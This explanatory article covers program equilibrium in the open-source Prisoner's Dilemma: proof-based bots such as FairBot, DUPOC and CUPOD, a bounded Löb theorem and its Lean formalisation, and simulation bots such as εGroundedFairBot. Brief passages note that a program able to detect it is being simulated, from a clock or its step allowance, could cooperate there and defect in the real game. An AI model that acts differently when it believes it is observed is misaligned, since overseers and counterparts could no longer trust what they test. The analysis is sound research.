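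With ordinary provability, a program built on the lemma cooperates under the same condition as FairBot. Let A and B be the statements that players A and B cooperate, and suppose player A uses Payor's condition, cooperating exactly when □(□A → B). If PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, so A cooperates. Conversely, if A cooperates, internal necessitation gives □A and then □□A. Distributivity applied to □(□A → B) then gives □B. So A cooperates exactly when PA proves that B cooperates, which is FairBot's condition. Showing that every program with FairBot's condition also satisfies Payor's requires Löb's theorem. Payor had hoped to get beyond Löb's theorem but concedes that the mechanism "really does echo" it.

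The new condition may be more useful when players have only probabilities. Let □x now mean that x has a probability above 0.9. Distributivity fails, because "if x, then y" and x can each have probability 0.91 while y has only 0.82. Löb's theorem also becomes implausible because, as Abram Demski observes in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), one can be confident that one's belief about x is accurate without thinking x likely. But line 2 of Payor's proof needs only the weaker rule that if PA proves that x implies y, and x is probable, then y is probable. This rule holds for probabilities, and Demski used it in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) to prove a probabilistic version of the lemma. Demski has not yet found a general decision procedure based on it, so players who are uncertain about each other still lack a full counterpart to FairBot.

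Other recent proposals change how the programs search. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* describes a version of FairBot that looks for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect at the same time, and acts on whichever it finds first. It cooperates with itself and defects against DefectBot, but runs forever if it finds neither. In *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time*, Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2026) has each program construct the proof it needs directly, because an exhaustive search takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

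## Programs that search for proofs of limited length

A designer can turn FairBot into a program that always stops by limiting the length of the proofs it looks for, but the program may then miss a proof that exists. Critch and colleagues study two programs with such a limit. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a budget of k symbols:

```
DUPOC(k), given the opponent's program X:
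    if a text of at most k symbols proves "X plays C against DUPOC(k)":
        play C
    otherwise:
        play D
```

CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", is its mirror image:

```
CUPOD(k), given the opponent's program X:
    if a text of at most k symbols proves "X plays D against CUPOD(k)":
        play D
    otherwise:
        play C
```

Both programs go through all texts of up to k symbols in alphabetical order and run a proof checker on each. The proof system is Peano arithmetic or an extension of it.

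Like FairBot, DUPOC cannot be exploited if the proof system proves only true statements. By the same argument, CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it. CUPOD seems kinder than DUPOC, and many readers of Critch and colleagues expected it to achieve mutual cooperation more easily.

The length limit can change the outcome even against DefectBot. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters. CUPOD(10⁹) can search proofs up to about 200,000 pages long, so it finds one and defects.

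### What two copies do

When DUPOC(k) plays its own copy, it cooperates only if it finds a proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates. The endless regress that seemed to threaten two FairBots looks even harder to escape here, because a text of k symbols cannot contain an endless chain of proofs about proofs. One might also reason that if the question is too circular to settle with any short proof, the search must fail and both copies must play D.

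Two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate if k is large enough, and two copies of CUPOD(k) defect. Critch and colleagues asked what two copies of DUPOC(k) would do at several talks, to a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed incorrectly that the search would end without finding a proof and the program would defect.

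With a budget of only 10, neither pair finds a proof, so two copies of DUPOC(10) defect and two copies of CUPOD(10) cooperate, as guessed. A large enough budget therefore raises each DUPOC's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers each CUPOD's from 2 to 1.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Critch (2019) published the explanation, a bounded version of Löb's theorem, in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. Many people had expected such a result, but Critch had never seen a satisfactory proof. Critch explains in the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that Pavel Pudlák's earlier work on bounded proofs did not quite apply, because these programs often refer to the lengths of the proofs that others write about them.

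Let p[k] be a statement about a whole number k, and let f be an increasing computable function that eventually exceeds every multiple of log k. Suppose that, for some k₁, the system proves:

for every k > k₁, if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p[k].

Then there is a number k₂ such that the system proves p[k] for every k > k₂. (The 2022 paper's notation asks only that f exceed some multiple of log k. This is too weak, because f(k) could then be smaller than the length of p[k] itself, and the condition would hold for false statements too.)

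Critch and colleagues make four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols.
- It allows abbreviations inside proofs.
- If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that this proof is valid in at most e × n symbols, for some constant e.

The 2019 theorem weakens the last of these assumptions by allowing any increasing computable function of n in place of e × n.

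For DUPOC, let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, so p[k] is true. The system can verify this implication from the code, so the theorem applies and DUPOC(k) cooperates for every large k. For CUPOD, let p[k] be "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". CUPOD(k) defects if it finds a proof of p[k], so the same argument shows that both copies defect.

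As in the unbounded case, the proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let s[k] be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof of at most √k symbols, then DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". With the lengths written in, the outline by Critch and colleagues becomes:

1. Suppose s[k] has a proof of at most √k symbols. The system can then prove that such a proof exists, in about e × √k symbols.
2. Together, these two proofs give a proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates. Its length is about (1 + e) × √k plus a few multiples of log k, which is less than k when k is large.
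3. DUPOC(k) finds this proof and cooperates. So if s[k] has a proof of at most √k symbols, DUPOC(k) cooperates.
4. Line 3 is what s[k] states, so lines 1 to 3 prove s[k] for all large k at once. This general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. For large k the result fits within √k symbols.
5. By lines 3 and 4, DUPOC(k) cooperates.

The theorem guarantees that a large enough k exists but does not specify how large it must be. Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objects that the threshold might be "non-standard", one of the infinitely large numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot rule out and that no real program could reach. The objection seems mistaken, because the threshold depends only on the lengths of particular finite proofs.

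For large k, two DUPOCs also form a program equilibrium, for the same reason that two FairBots do. Critch (2016) contrasts this equilibrium with those of Tennenholtz and Fortnow, which depend on testing whether the two programs are equal. Two DUPOCs can cooperate without having the same text or budget. If each program's budget includes a small allowance for the length of the opponent's text, DUPOC(m) and DUPOC(n) cooperate whenever m and n are both above some threshold.

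More generally, DUPOC cooperates with programs that Critch calls G-fair, where G is the allowance for the opponent's length. Roughly, a G-fair program cooperates with any opponent whose cooperation it can verify within its budget. If a program's code is too tangled for DUPOC to analyse, DUPOC defects, even if the program would have cooperated. DUPOC therefore rewards code that others can verify and programs that reward such code.

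Critch and colleagues extend this to human institutions. Two companies could inspect each other's policies and staff, attach the records to a signed document, and state in it that both will cooperate. If each company has adopted the DUPOC-like policy "we cooperate once we know that they will", reading the document is enough to make the statement true, even though nothing in it is enforceable. If the companies instead have a CUPOD-like policy, revealing how they work could lead both to defect. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions to adopt the DUPOC-like policy before they reveal how they work. The analogy depends on the companies following their written policies, and inspection records are much weaker evidence of what a company will do than source code is of what a program will do.

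### Conditional and probabilistic versions

DUPOC looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. CIMCIC(k), "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", looks for a proof of the weaker statement that if it cooperates, its opponent cooperates. It is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it has proved this statement, and then its opponent cooperates too.

Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other when k is large. Suppose there is a proof of at most k/2 symbols that both cooperate. A few more lines turn it into a proof of the conditional statement that each program searches for, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. A short proof of mutual cooperation would therefore guarantee mutual cooperation, and by Critch's theorem such a proof exists when k is large. CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other for the same reason.

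The probabilistic version of DUPOC has a second setting, q. It looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q; otherwise it defects. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random draws are independent. With q = 0.9, these values are 80% and 81%, and each player's expected payoff is 1 + q = 1.9. The pair is an equilibrium because if one player cooperates with probability below q, the other always defects, and the first gets at most 1.

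Critch and colleagues take this result as a sign that such cooperation might also arise between institutions that see each other only imperfectly. The theorem does not cover that case, because only the actions in it are random and both programs still read each other's full code.

They also describe DIMCID(k), short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection", which is meant to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. In an exercise, they say that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is wrong and that DIMCID defects against every program once k is large enough.

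In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Adding a few lines to a proof that DIMCID defects therefore gives a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", whoever the opponent is. DIMCID defects when it finds this second proof, so a proof of its own defection would make it defect. The bounded Löb theorem then shows that DIMCID does defect. Against CooperateBot, DIMCID gets 3 and its opponent gets 0.

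CIMCIC doesn't have this problem. A short proof that it defects would make its condition true and lead it to cooperate, so no such proof can exist. DIMCID's designers presumably had in mind an opponent that defects because DIMCID cooperates, but logical implication doesn't express that "because". Critch had already reported in his 2016 blog post that a program called IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot "and everyone else, for that matter".

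### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k), DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Exchanging C and D turns each program into the other, which suggests that they play opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. Critch and colleagues could not complete this argument, because exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them in the proof system. If the system represents C by 0 and D by 1, for instance, it can prove different things about the two numbers, and a proof about one action may be longer than the corresponding proof about the other.

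Duclaux and colleagues complete it by building a system that treats the two actions alike. They add two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. They write this axiom in both orders, count every symbol as one unit of length, and name programs so that exchanging the two symbols also exchanges the actions inside the programs. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof then produces another valid proof of the same length.

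Suppose DUPOC(k) found a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates. Exchanging the symbols would turn it into an equally long proof that DUPOC(k) defects, which CUPOD(k) would find. DUPOC would then cooperate and CUPOD would defect, contrary to both proofs. Starting from a proof found by CUPOD leads to the same contradiction. So neither search succeeds, and both programs play their defaults. DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. This holds for every budget k.

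The result settles the conjecture for the symmetric system, but not for every system that Critch and colleagues allow. For an asymmetric system to have another outcome, one program would have to prove, within k symbols, that the other's search of length k fails.

### Proving that a search fails

When a search for a proof of limited length fails, the proof system can always prove that it failed, because the search covers only finitely many texts. Duclaux and colleagues show that this proof can be longer than the search's own limit. They consider AntiBot, a program that looks for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found one, the system would have proved a false statement, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. If the system could always prove such a failure within k symbols, it could also prove within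 k symbols that AntiBot defects. AntiBot would then find that proof and cooperate, which is a contradiction.

This matters when one program's cooperation depends on the failure of its own search. CupodTrollBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is exactly CUPOD(k), and otherwise cooperates. It therefore cooperates with DUPOC(k), because a sound system cannot prove the false statement that DUPOC(k) is CUPOD(k). But DUPOC(k) cooperates in return only if it can prove, within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search fails. The system can easily prove that the texts of DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) differ, but it must also prove that it contains no short proof that they are the same, which an inconsistent system would contain.

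Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Con(n) takes about log n symbols to write down, and a consistent system can prove it for any given n. Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pudlák in 1986 showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε above zero. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives an upper bound polynomial in n. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) uses the lower bound to derive Gödel's theorem that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. If the system could, that single proof would cover all n and yield a proof of each Con(n) in about log n symbols, which is fewer than the lower bound allows.

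These bounds leave open whether the system can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. A proof of √n symbols would fit within a limit of n symbols, but a proof of n² symbols would not. If DUPOC finds the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot, then Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. So if someone showed that Con(n) always needs clearly more than that, DUPOC would defect against CupodTrollBot, and all similar matches would be settled the same way. Duclaux and colleagues assume by convention that such proofs do not fit, and repeat their analysis on the opposite assumption.

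### PrudentBot with a budget

Critch and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but exploits CooperateBot, has a bounded version. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that limits the proof in each of its two tests, the cooperation test and the DefectBot test, to k symbols. The table lists PrudentBot's action first.

| PrudentBot's opponent | If proofs that searches fail don't fit in the budget | If they do fit |
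|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| DUPOC(k) | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC(k) | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD(k) | D, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot(k) | D, D | C, C |

PrudentBot is certain to defect against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. Against its own copy, PrudentBot has to prove that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy defects because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails, so PrudentBot has to prove within k symbols that a search of length k fails. Nobody knows whether it can, so two bounded PrudentBots may get 2 each or only 1 each. The bounded program answers the question only in part, because Barasz and colleagues valued PrudentBot for also cooperating with FairBot and with itself, and it is not known whether the bounded version does either.

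Barasz and colleagues solved the problem for unbounded searches by running the DefectBot test in a stronger system. Duclaux and colleagues use the same system for every search, so the only comparable change is a higher limit on proof length for that test. A much higher limit might be enough, since Con(n) has a proof of polynomial length, but Duclaux and colleagues give both tests the same limit.

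The last open problem from Critch and colleagues involves the same obstacle. They add a third action, encroach (E), which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. A player who encroaches on a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with −2, while mutual encroachment gives both 0. They ask for a program that tries first for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroaches if both fail. Its search for a proof of mutual defection must account for the fact that a search for a proof of mutual cooperation has failed.

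The table shows what Duclaux and colleagues contribute to all ten of the 2022 problems.

| Open problem from 2022 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Prove Löb's theorem with a proof that refers to itself | Not addressed |
| 2. Find when DUPOCs lead a whole population to reward verifiable cooperation | Simulations, but no general condition |
| 3. DUPOC against CUPOD | Settled for the symmetric system: D, C |
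| 4. Run two DUPOCs with a guided search on an ordinary computer | Not addressed |
| 5. CUPOD against CIMCIC | Reduced to questions about the length of consistency proofs |
| 6. DUPOC against DIMCID | Settled: D, D |
| 7. Develop a provability logic that keeps track of proof lengths | Not addressed |
| 8. Compute the budget that each match requires | Not addressed |
| 9. Construct a bounded PrudentBot | Constructed, but several of its matches are undecided |
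| 10. Construct the program for three actions | Not addressed |

In problem 5, both programs cooperate if CIMCIC finds its proof. If CIMCIC fails and CUPOD finds a proof that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If both searches fail, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues had already narrowed the match down to these three outcomes, and Duclaux and colleagues identify the exact proofs that determine which one occurs.

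Problem 1 is about making Löb's theorem easier to understand. In *Open technical problem*, Critch observes that human documents often refer to themselves, but single sentences rarely do. A proof that began "this proof is a proof of C" might therefore seem more natural than one built on a self-referring sentence. Critch estimated that finding such a proof would take about three months.

### The machine-checked version

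Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, as the "easy" exercise about DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote the theory in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Their formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. They designed the definitions and theorem statements themselves, but language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the code. The kernel rejects any invalid proof, so an agent's mistakes cannot make a false theorem pass.

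About 96,000 of the lines prove a bound on how many symbols the system needs to verify a proof of n symbols. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this number is proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial in n of degree 16. This is enough for the bounded Löb theorem, because the argument only needs to verify proofs far shorter than k. In the version above, √k would have to be replaced by a much smaller power of k, or by a power of log k.

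Lean checks the bounded Löb theorem, the argument that exchanges C and D, and the outcomes of matches between programs. Twelve programs form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with itself, and Lean confirms the outcome for 69 of them. For the other nine, it confirms which outcome follows if a particular proof fits in the budget and which follows if it doesn't.

Lean cannot check whether the definitions describe what people mean by a program, a proof length or a match. Readers have to judge that, but they need to read only ten new definitions and those taken from an existing logic library. The calculations of equilibria and the population simulations in the same paper use ordinary software. The Lean proofs show what the programs would do if someone ran them, but no one ran the proof searches, which would take far too long.

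### Is proof search practical?

Searching for proofs in alphabetical order is infeasible. Python has 100 printable characters, so there are 10⁴⁰ texts of 20 characters. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3 × 10²³ years, and any useful proof is much longer. Oesterheld raised this objection to proof-based programs, and Cooper and colleagues likewise consider simulation more practical.

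Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both DUPOCs began their search with the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Proof assistants such as HOL and Coq already use rules of thumb to find proofs much faster than an exhaustive search could. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a guided search could finish on an ordinary home computer. They concede that the search would be slower if the programs had to allow for more variation in each other's code.

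This is a good answer for programs whose authors expect each other's designs, but only when the search succeeds. DUPOC may stop early if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. But against CUPOD(k) there is no proof of either action within the budget, so an exhaustive search has to check every text. A guided search can give up sooner, and the program still can't be exploited if it then defects. However, the opponent then has to analyse the search heuristics too, because it must prove that the guided search will find the right proof, not just that one exists.

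Opaque programs are harder to prove things about. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and a statement about an opponent has to identify that opponent's program. Identifying a large neural network could take billions of symbols, and there may be no proof of manageable length showing what the network will do. Without a proof, DUPOC defects even if the network would have cooperated, and CUPOD cooperates even if the network defects.

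Critch and colleagues suggest that the results might also hold for agents that do not use formal proofs, provided they can derive beliefs from other beliefs and can represent both those derivations and how much effort they take. In a blog post, Critch suspects that the same self-fulfilling reasoning could appear in neural networks, but admits that this is much harder to make precise. Duclaux and colleagues hope that methods for interpreting the internal computations of neural networks will help other agents reason about them, but say that much remains to be done before the theory applies to language models. A program can still run an opaque opponent, even if it cannot prove anything about it.

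## A program that simulates its opponent

The simplest way to use a simulation is to run the opponent's program and copy the action it outputs. Howard had already seen that two programs that simulate each other never halt, because every run starts another. Players in a program game submit their programs at the same time. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld points out that copying would work if they moved in turn, because if player 1 published a copier first, player 2 would do best to submit a program that cooperates.

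In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld solves this with a small random chance of cooperating without a simulation. The program, εGroundedFairBot, has a fixed setting ε between 0 and 1:

```
εGroundedFairBot, given the opponent's program X:
    with probability ε:
        play C
    otherwise:
        run X on the text of εGroundedFairBot
        play whatever X plays
```

### Why two copies halt and cooperate

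Suppose both players submit this program. When player 1's copy runs player 2's, the simulated copy also has probability ε of playing C at once. If it doesn't, it runs player 1's program again, and so on. The chance that a program sets off at least n nested calls is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so both programs halt with probability 1. The average number of nested calls is

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε,

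which is slightly less than 1/ε. With ε = 0.01 the average is 99, and about one run in 150 needs 500 calls or more.

The last call in the chain plays C. The program that made this call copies the C, and so does each program further up the chain. Both players therefore cooperate every time, although each program cooperates unconditionally only with probability ε.

The same result follows from two equations. Let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 cooperate. Then

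x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x,

and the only solution is x = y = 1. With ε = 0 the equations would require only that x = y, so mutual defection would satisfy them too. Van der Hoek and colleagues ran into this ambiguity with players who cooperate if and only if the other does. Here, even a tiny ε removes it.

The players don't have to choose the same ε. According to Oesterheld's later note, one of them may even set it to zero and submit a pure copier, because the other program's ε is enough to end the chain.

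### How large ε can be

Suppose player 2 submits εGroundedFairBot and player 1 submits some other program that cooperates with it with probability p. Player 2's program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated action, which is C with probability p. It therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Cooperating costs a player one unit and brings the other player two, so player 1 expects

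1 − p + 2[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, player 1's expected payoff rises with p, so player 1 does best to cooperate with certainty and earns 2. If ε is exactly 1/2, every p gives 2, and if ε is above 1/2, player 1 does best to defect. Two copies of εGroundedFairBot are therefore a program equilibrium if ε is above zero and at most 1/2.

| ε | Average nested calls when two copies play | DefectBot's payoff against εGroundedFairBot | εGroundedFairBot's payoff against DefectBot |
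|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

How large ε can be depends on the payoffs. Cooperating raises the probability that the other program cooperates by 1 − ε, so it is worthwhile if 1 − ε times the gain from the other's cooperation is at least the loss from one's own. In Oesterheld's note, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, so a player loses one unit by cooperating and gains three when the other player cooperates. The condition is then 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, and ε can be as high as 2/3.

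The calculation assumes that player 1's program is as likely to cooperate in the simulation as in the real game. This holds because the program receives the same input both times, the text of εGroundedFairBot. A program that could detect the simulation, for example from the computer's clock, might cooperate there and defect in the real game.

### Strategies for a repeated game

εGroundedFairBot resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Oesterheld generalises the idea to other strategies and other two-player games. A policy π specifies an opening action and a reply to each action of the opponent. The program εGroundedπBot plays the opening action with probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent and plays π's reply to the simulated action.

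Each nested call then corresponds to an earlier round of a repeated game. Suppose two such programs meet, and player 1's program sets off three nested calls before one of them plays its opening action:

| Round | Whose program acts | What determines the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 2's | Its opening action |
| 2 | Player 1's | Its reply to round 1 |
| 3 | Player 2's | Its reply to round 2 |
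| 4 | Player 1's, in the real game | Its reply to round 3 |

The program works backwards from the last round, but the result is the action that player 1 would take in round 4 of a repeated game in which each player sees only the opponent's previous action. The number of rounds is random, as if the game ended after each round with probability ε. Player 2's program starts a separate chain of simulations, usually of a different length.

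When tit-for-tat plays a constant defector in the repeated game, it gets 0 in the first round and the defector gets 3. In every later round both get 1. The first round is also the last with probability ε, so the expected payoffs in the final round are 1 − ε for tit-for-tat and 1 + 2ε for the defector, as in the program game. The limit on ε is also the same, since with these payoffs tit-for-tat sustains cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 1/2. Oesterheld proves more generally that the programs inherit properties of the strategies they are based on.

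If the program opened with D instead but otherwise still copied its opponent, two such programs would always defect and earn 1 each. This would not be an equilibrium, because a player who switched to CooperateBot would earn 2 − 2ε.

In games with degrees of cooperation, a policy can also increase its cooperation gradually. Oesterheld suggests in Filan's interview that a program might always be slightly more cooperative than its opponent. Suppose each player can give the other up to ten units, and a policy starts by giving nothing and then gives one unit more than the opponent last gave. Two such programs with ε = 0.01 each give the full ten units about 90% of the time, but neither ever gives more than one unit to a player who gives nothing.

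Other well-known strategies depend on more than the opponent's last action. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent has defected once and then defects forever, so it needs the whole history. Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so the program would have to simulate itself as well as the opponent. With two simulations per call, new calls start faster than old ones end unless ε is at least 1/2. The same problem arises with three or more players.

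### Equilibria out of reach

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, remembering one action is enough for mutual cooperation. But even in two-player games, Cooper and colleagues find that these programs fall well short of Tennenholtz's folk theorem. In one of their examples, a trust game, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns $4. Both players prefer sending and returning, which leaves player 1 with $4 and player 2 with $2, to player 1 keeping the $3.

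The harshest policy for player 1 is to send the money unless the simulated player 2 is greedy. This deters a player 2 who is always greedy and who would get only 6ε on average. It does not deter one who is greedy at random with probability q. The simulation and the real game use separate random draws, so player 1 often simulates a fair action and then meets a greedy one. Player 2 expects

(1 − (1 − ε)q) × (2 + 4q),

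where the first factor is the chance that player 1 sends the money and the second is what player 2 then gets. With a very small ε and q = 1/4, this is about 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, which is more than the 2 that player 2 gets by always being fair. The agreement therefore fails, although it gives both players more than their minimax values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, occasional cheating doesn't pay, because each unit gained by defecting costs almost two units in lost cooperation. Agreements under which a player is supposed to randomise cause a further difficulty, since a single simulated action cannot show whether the player is keeping to the agreed probabilities.

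### Compared with reading text and searching for proofs

Simulation avoids the fragility of CliqueBot. εGroundedFairBot responds only to what the opponent does, so extra spaces, renamed variables and a different programming language make no difference as long as it can run the opponent's code. If Oesterheld's two programmers, who wrote the same rule in a different order, had both used εGroundedFairBot's rule, their programs would cooperate, even with different values of ε.

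The program is also far easier to write than one that searches for proofs. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post on ways to avoid nested simulation, gives a version in a few lines of Python. Cooper and colleagues stress that simulation also works on programs that nobody can interpret, such as large neural networks, because it only requires running them. This seems to be the strongest reason to prefer simulation for AI systems. εGroundedFairBot and some proof-searching programs also cooperate with each other.

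Unlike FairBot, εGroundedFairBot can be exploited, since it cooperates with a defector with probability ε. The loss is small, because its player expects a payoff of at least 1 − ε whatever the opponent submits. Lowering ε reduces the loss but increases the running time. If one run of a large model took a minute, two copies with ε = 0.01 would each need more than an hour and a half on average. Filan finds this wasteful, because the time needed to prove that two programs cooperate doesn't depend on ε.

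Oesterheld replies that a compiler could shorten the process. If it recognised both programs as εGroundedπBots, it could draw the number of calls at random once instead of making the calls. For two εGroundedFairBots, it could determine that the answer is C however many calls there are. But this requires readable code, so it would not speed up matches against opaque opponents, for which simulation is most useful.

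### Cooperating with CooperateBot

Like FairBot, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could get 3. Ideally, a program would check whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. Filan points out that this is hard to do by simulation, because a version of the program that defects has a different text, and the opponent may respond differently to it.

Oesterheld is not sure that cooperating with CooperateBot is a mistake, because the other player may have chosen it at random from a hierarchy of programs. Level 0 is CooperateBot. The level 1 program cooperates if player 1's program cooperates with CooperateBot, the level 2 program cooperates if player 1's program cooperates with the level 1 program, and so on. Suppose that each level is 1 − ε times as likely as the one below. By defecting against one level, player 1 gains one unit if player 2 has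 chosen that level, but loses two units if player 2 has chosen the next. Player 1 therefore gains nothing on average by defecting if ε is at most 1/2, the same limit as before. Oesterheld would take this possibility seriously if the opponent's author knew the literature on program equilibrium, but not if the author had thought about the game for only ten minutes.

### Opponents that take too long

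εGroundedFairBot also needs an opponent that halts. If the opponent runs forever, so does εGroundedFairBot, except when it cooperates outright. The consequences depend on the rules. If programs that never halt count as playing D, an endless loop earns its author no more than DefectBot would. But if the rules punish any program that exceeds a time limit, an opponent can stall until just before the limit, defect, and leave the simulating program too little time to finish.

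Even an opponent that would copy cooperation may defect if its simulation runs out of time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second and copies the result, or defects if there is none. Suppose that one second is enough for 100 nested calls, alternating between BudgetBot and εGroundedFairBot. Only εGroundedFairBot can end the chain, which it does with probability ε at each of its 50 calls. With ε = 0.01, the chain is still running after one second about 60% of the time, and BudgetBot defects. With ε = 0.1, this happens about 0.5% of the time, which is a reason not to make ε too small.

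The post also describes two attempts to avoid nested simulation. The first program cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. This takes only two calls against εGroundedFairBot, but a program can pass the test by cooperating with opponents that ignore their input and defecting against all others. The second program edits a copy of the opponent's code so that every simulation of itself returns C, and cooperates if the edited code can no longer output D. εGroundedFairBot passes this test too. But two copies of the second program defect against each other, because neither contains a simulation to replace and neither can determine the other's output.

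A commenter on the post proposes giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, part of which it can pass on to any program it runs, so every chain of simulations would end after a limited time. But if programs could read how many steps they had left, a program could detect the real game by its full allowance, and defect there while cooperating in simulations. εGroundedFairBot avoids this because it ends the chain at random and gives a simulated opponent the same input as a real one.

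## Simulation with three or more players

εGroundedFairBot runs one opponent once and responds to one action. With three players, a program may have to run both opponents and work out which of them defected first. Cooper and colleagues show why the two-player design fails at this, and replace it with a program that simulates a whole history of play.

### Two ways the two-player program fails

Suppose three programs each act at once with probability ε and otherwise simulate both opponents. Each program then makes 2(1 − ε) calls on average, so the calls multiply if ε is below 1/2, as they do for two-player programs that simulate twice. Let h be the probability that a program halts. It halts if it acts at once or if both of its simulations halt, so

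h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε), and for ε below 1/2 the smaller one is correct. With ε = 0.01, the programs halt about 1% of the time.

Simulating only one opponent avoids this and is enough in some games. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that each cooperator gives everyone one unit and each defector keeps two. A program can pick an opponent at random, simulate it and copy its action. If player 1 defects with probability q, each of the other two programs defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), and player 1 gains nothing if ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to identify the original defector, because each defection hurts all the other players.

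Cooper and colleagues' main example is a game in which the punisher does need to know who defected. Players 2 and 3 each choose between C, which gives each of the three players 3 units, and D, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect, or punish one of the others by moving 3 units from that player to the other.

| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
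|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone cooperates** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Player 2 defects and nobody responds** | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| **Player 1 punishes player 2** | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| **Player 3 defects in return** | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| **Both of these responses** | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| **Player 3 defects in return, but player 1 punishes player 3** | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Player 2 regrets defecting only if the two responses occur together. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program and gets D. Player 2 may have defected first, or player 2's program may have simulated player 3's, found a defection and retaliated. If player 1 punishes the wrong player, the player who defected first gets 11.

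Choosing at random whom to simulate doesn't solve the problem. To deter player 2, player 1's probability of simulating player 2 would have to exceed its probability of simulating player 3 by at least 2/3. Deterring player 3 would require the reverse, and both conditions can't hold at once.

### Time steps from shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by letting all the programs read the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each player's program, which they call a correlated εGroundedπBot, works as follows:

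1. Count the numbers on the list before the first one that is below ε. Call this count T.
2. For each t from 1 to T, run all the players' programs, including its own, on the same list with the first T + 1 − t numbers removed. Record their actions as time step t.
3. Apply a policy to this history of T time steps and play the action it gives. If T is 0, the history is empty, and the program plays its opening action.

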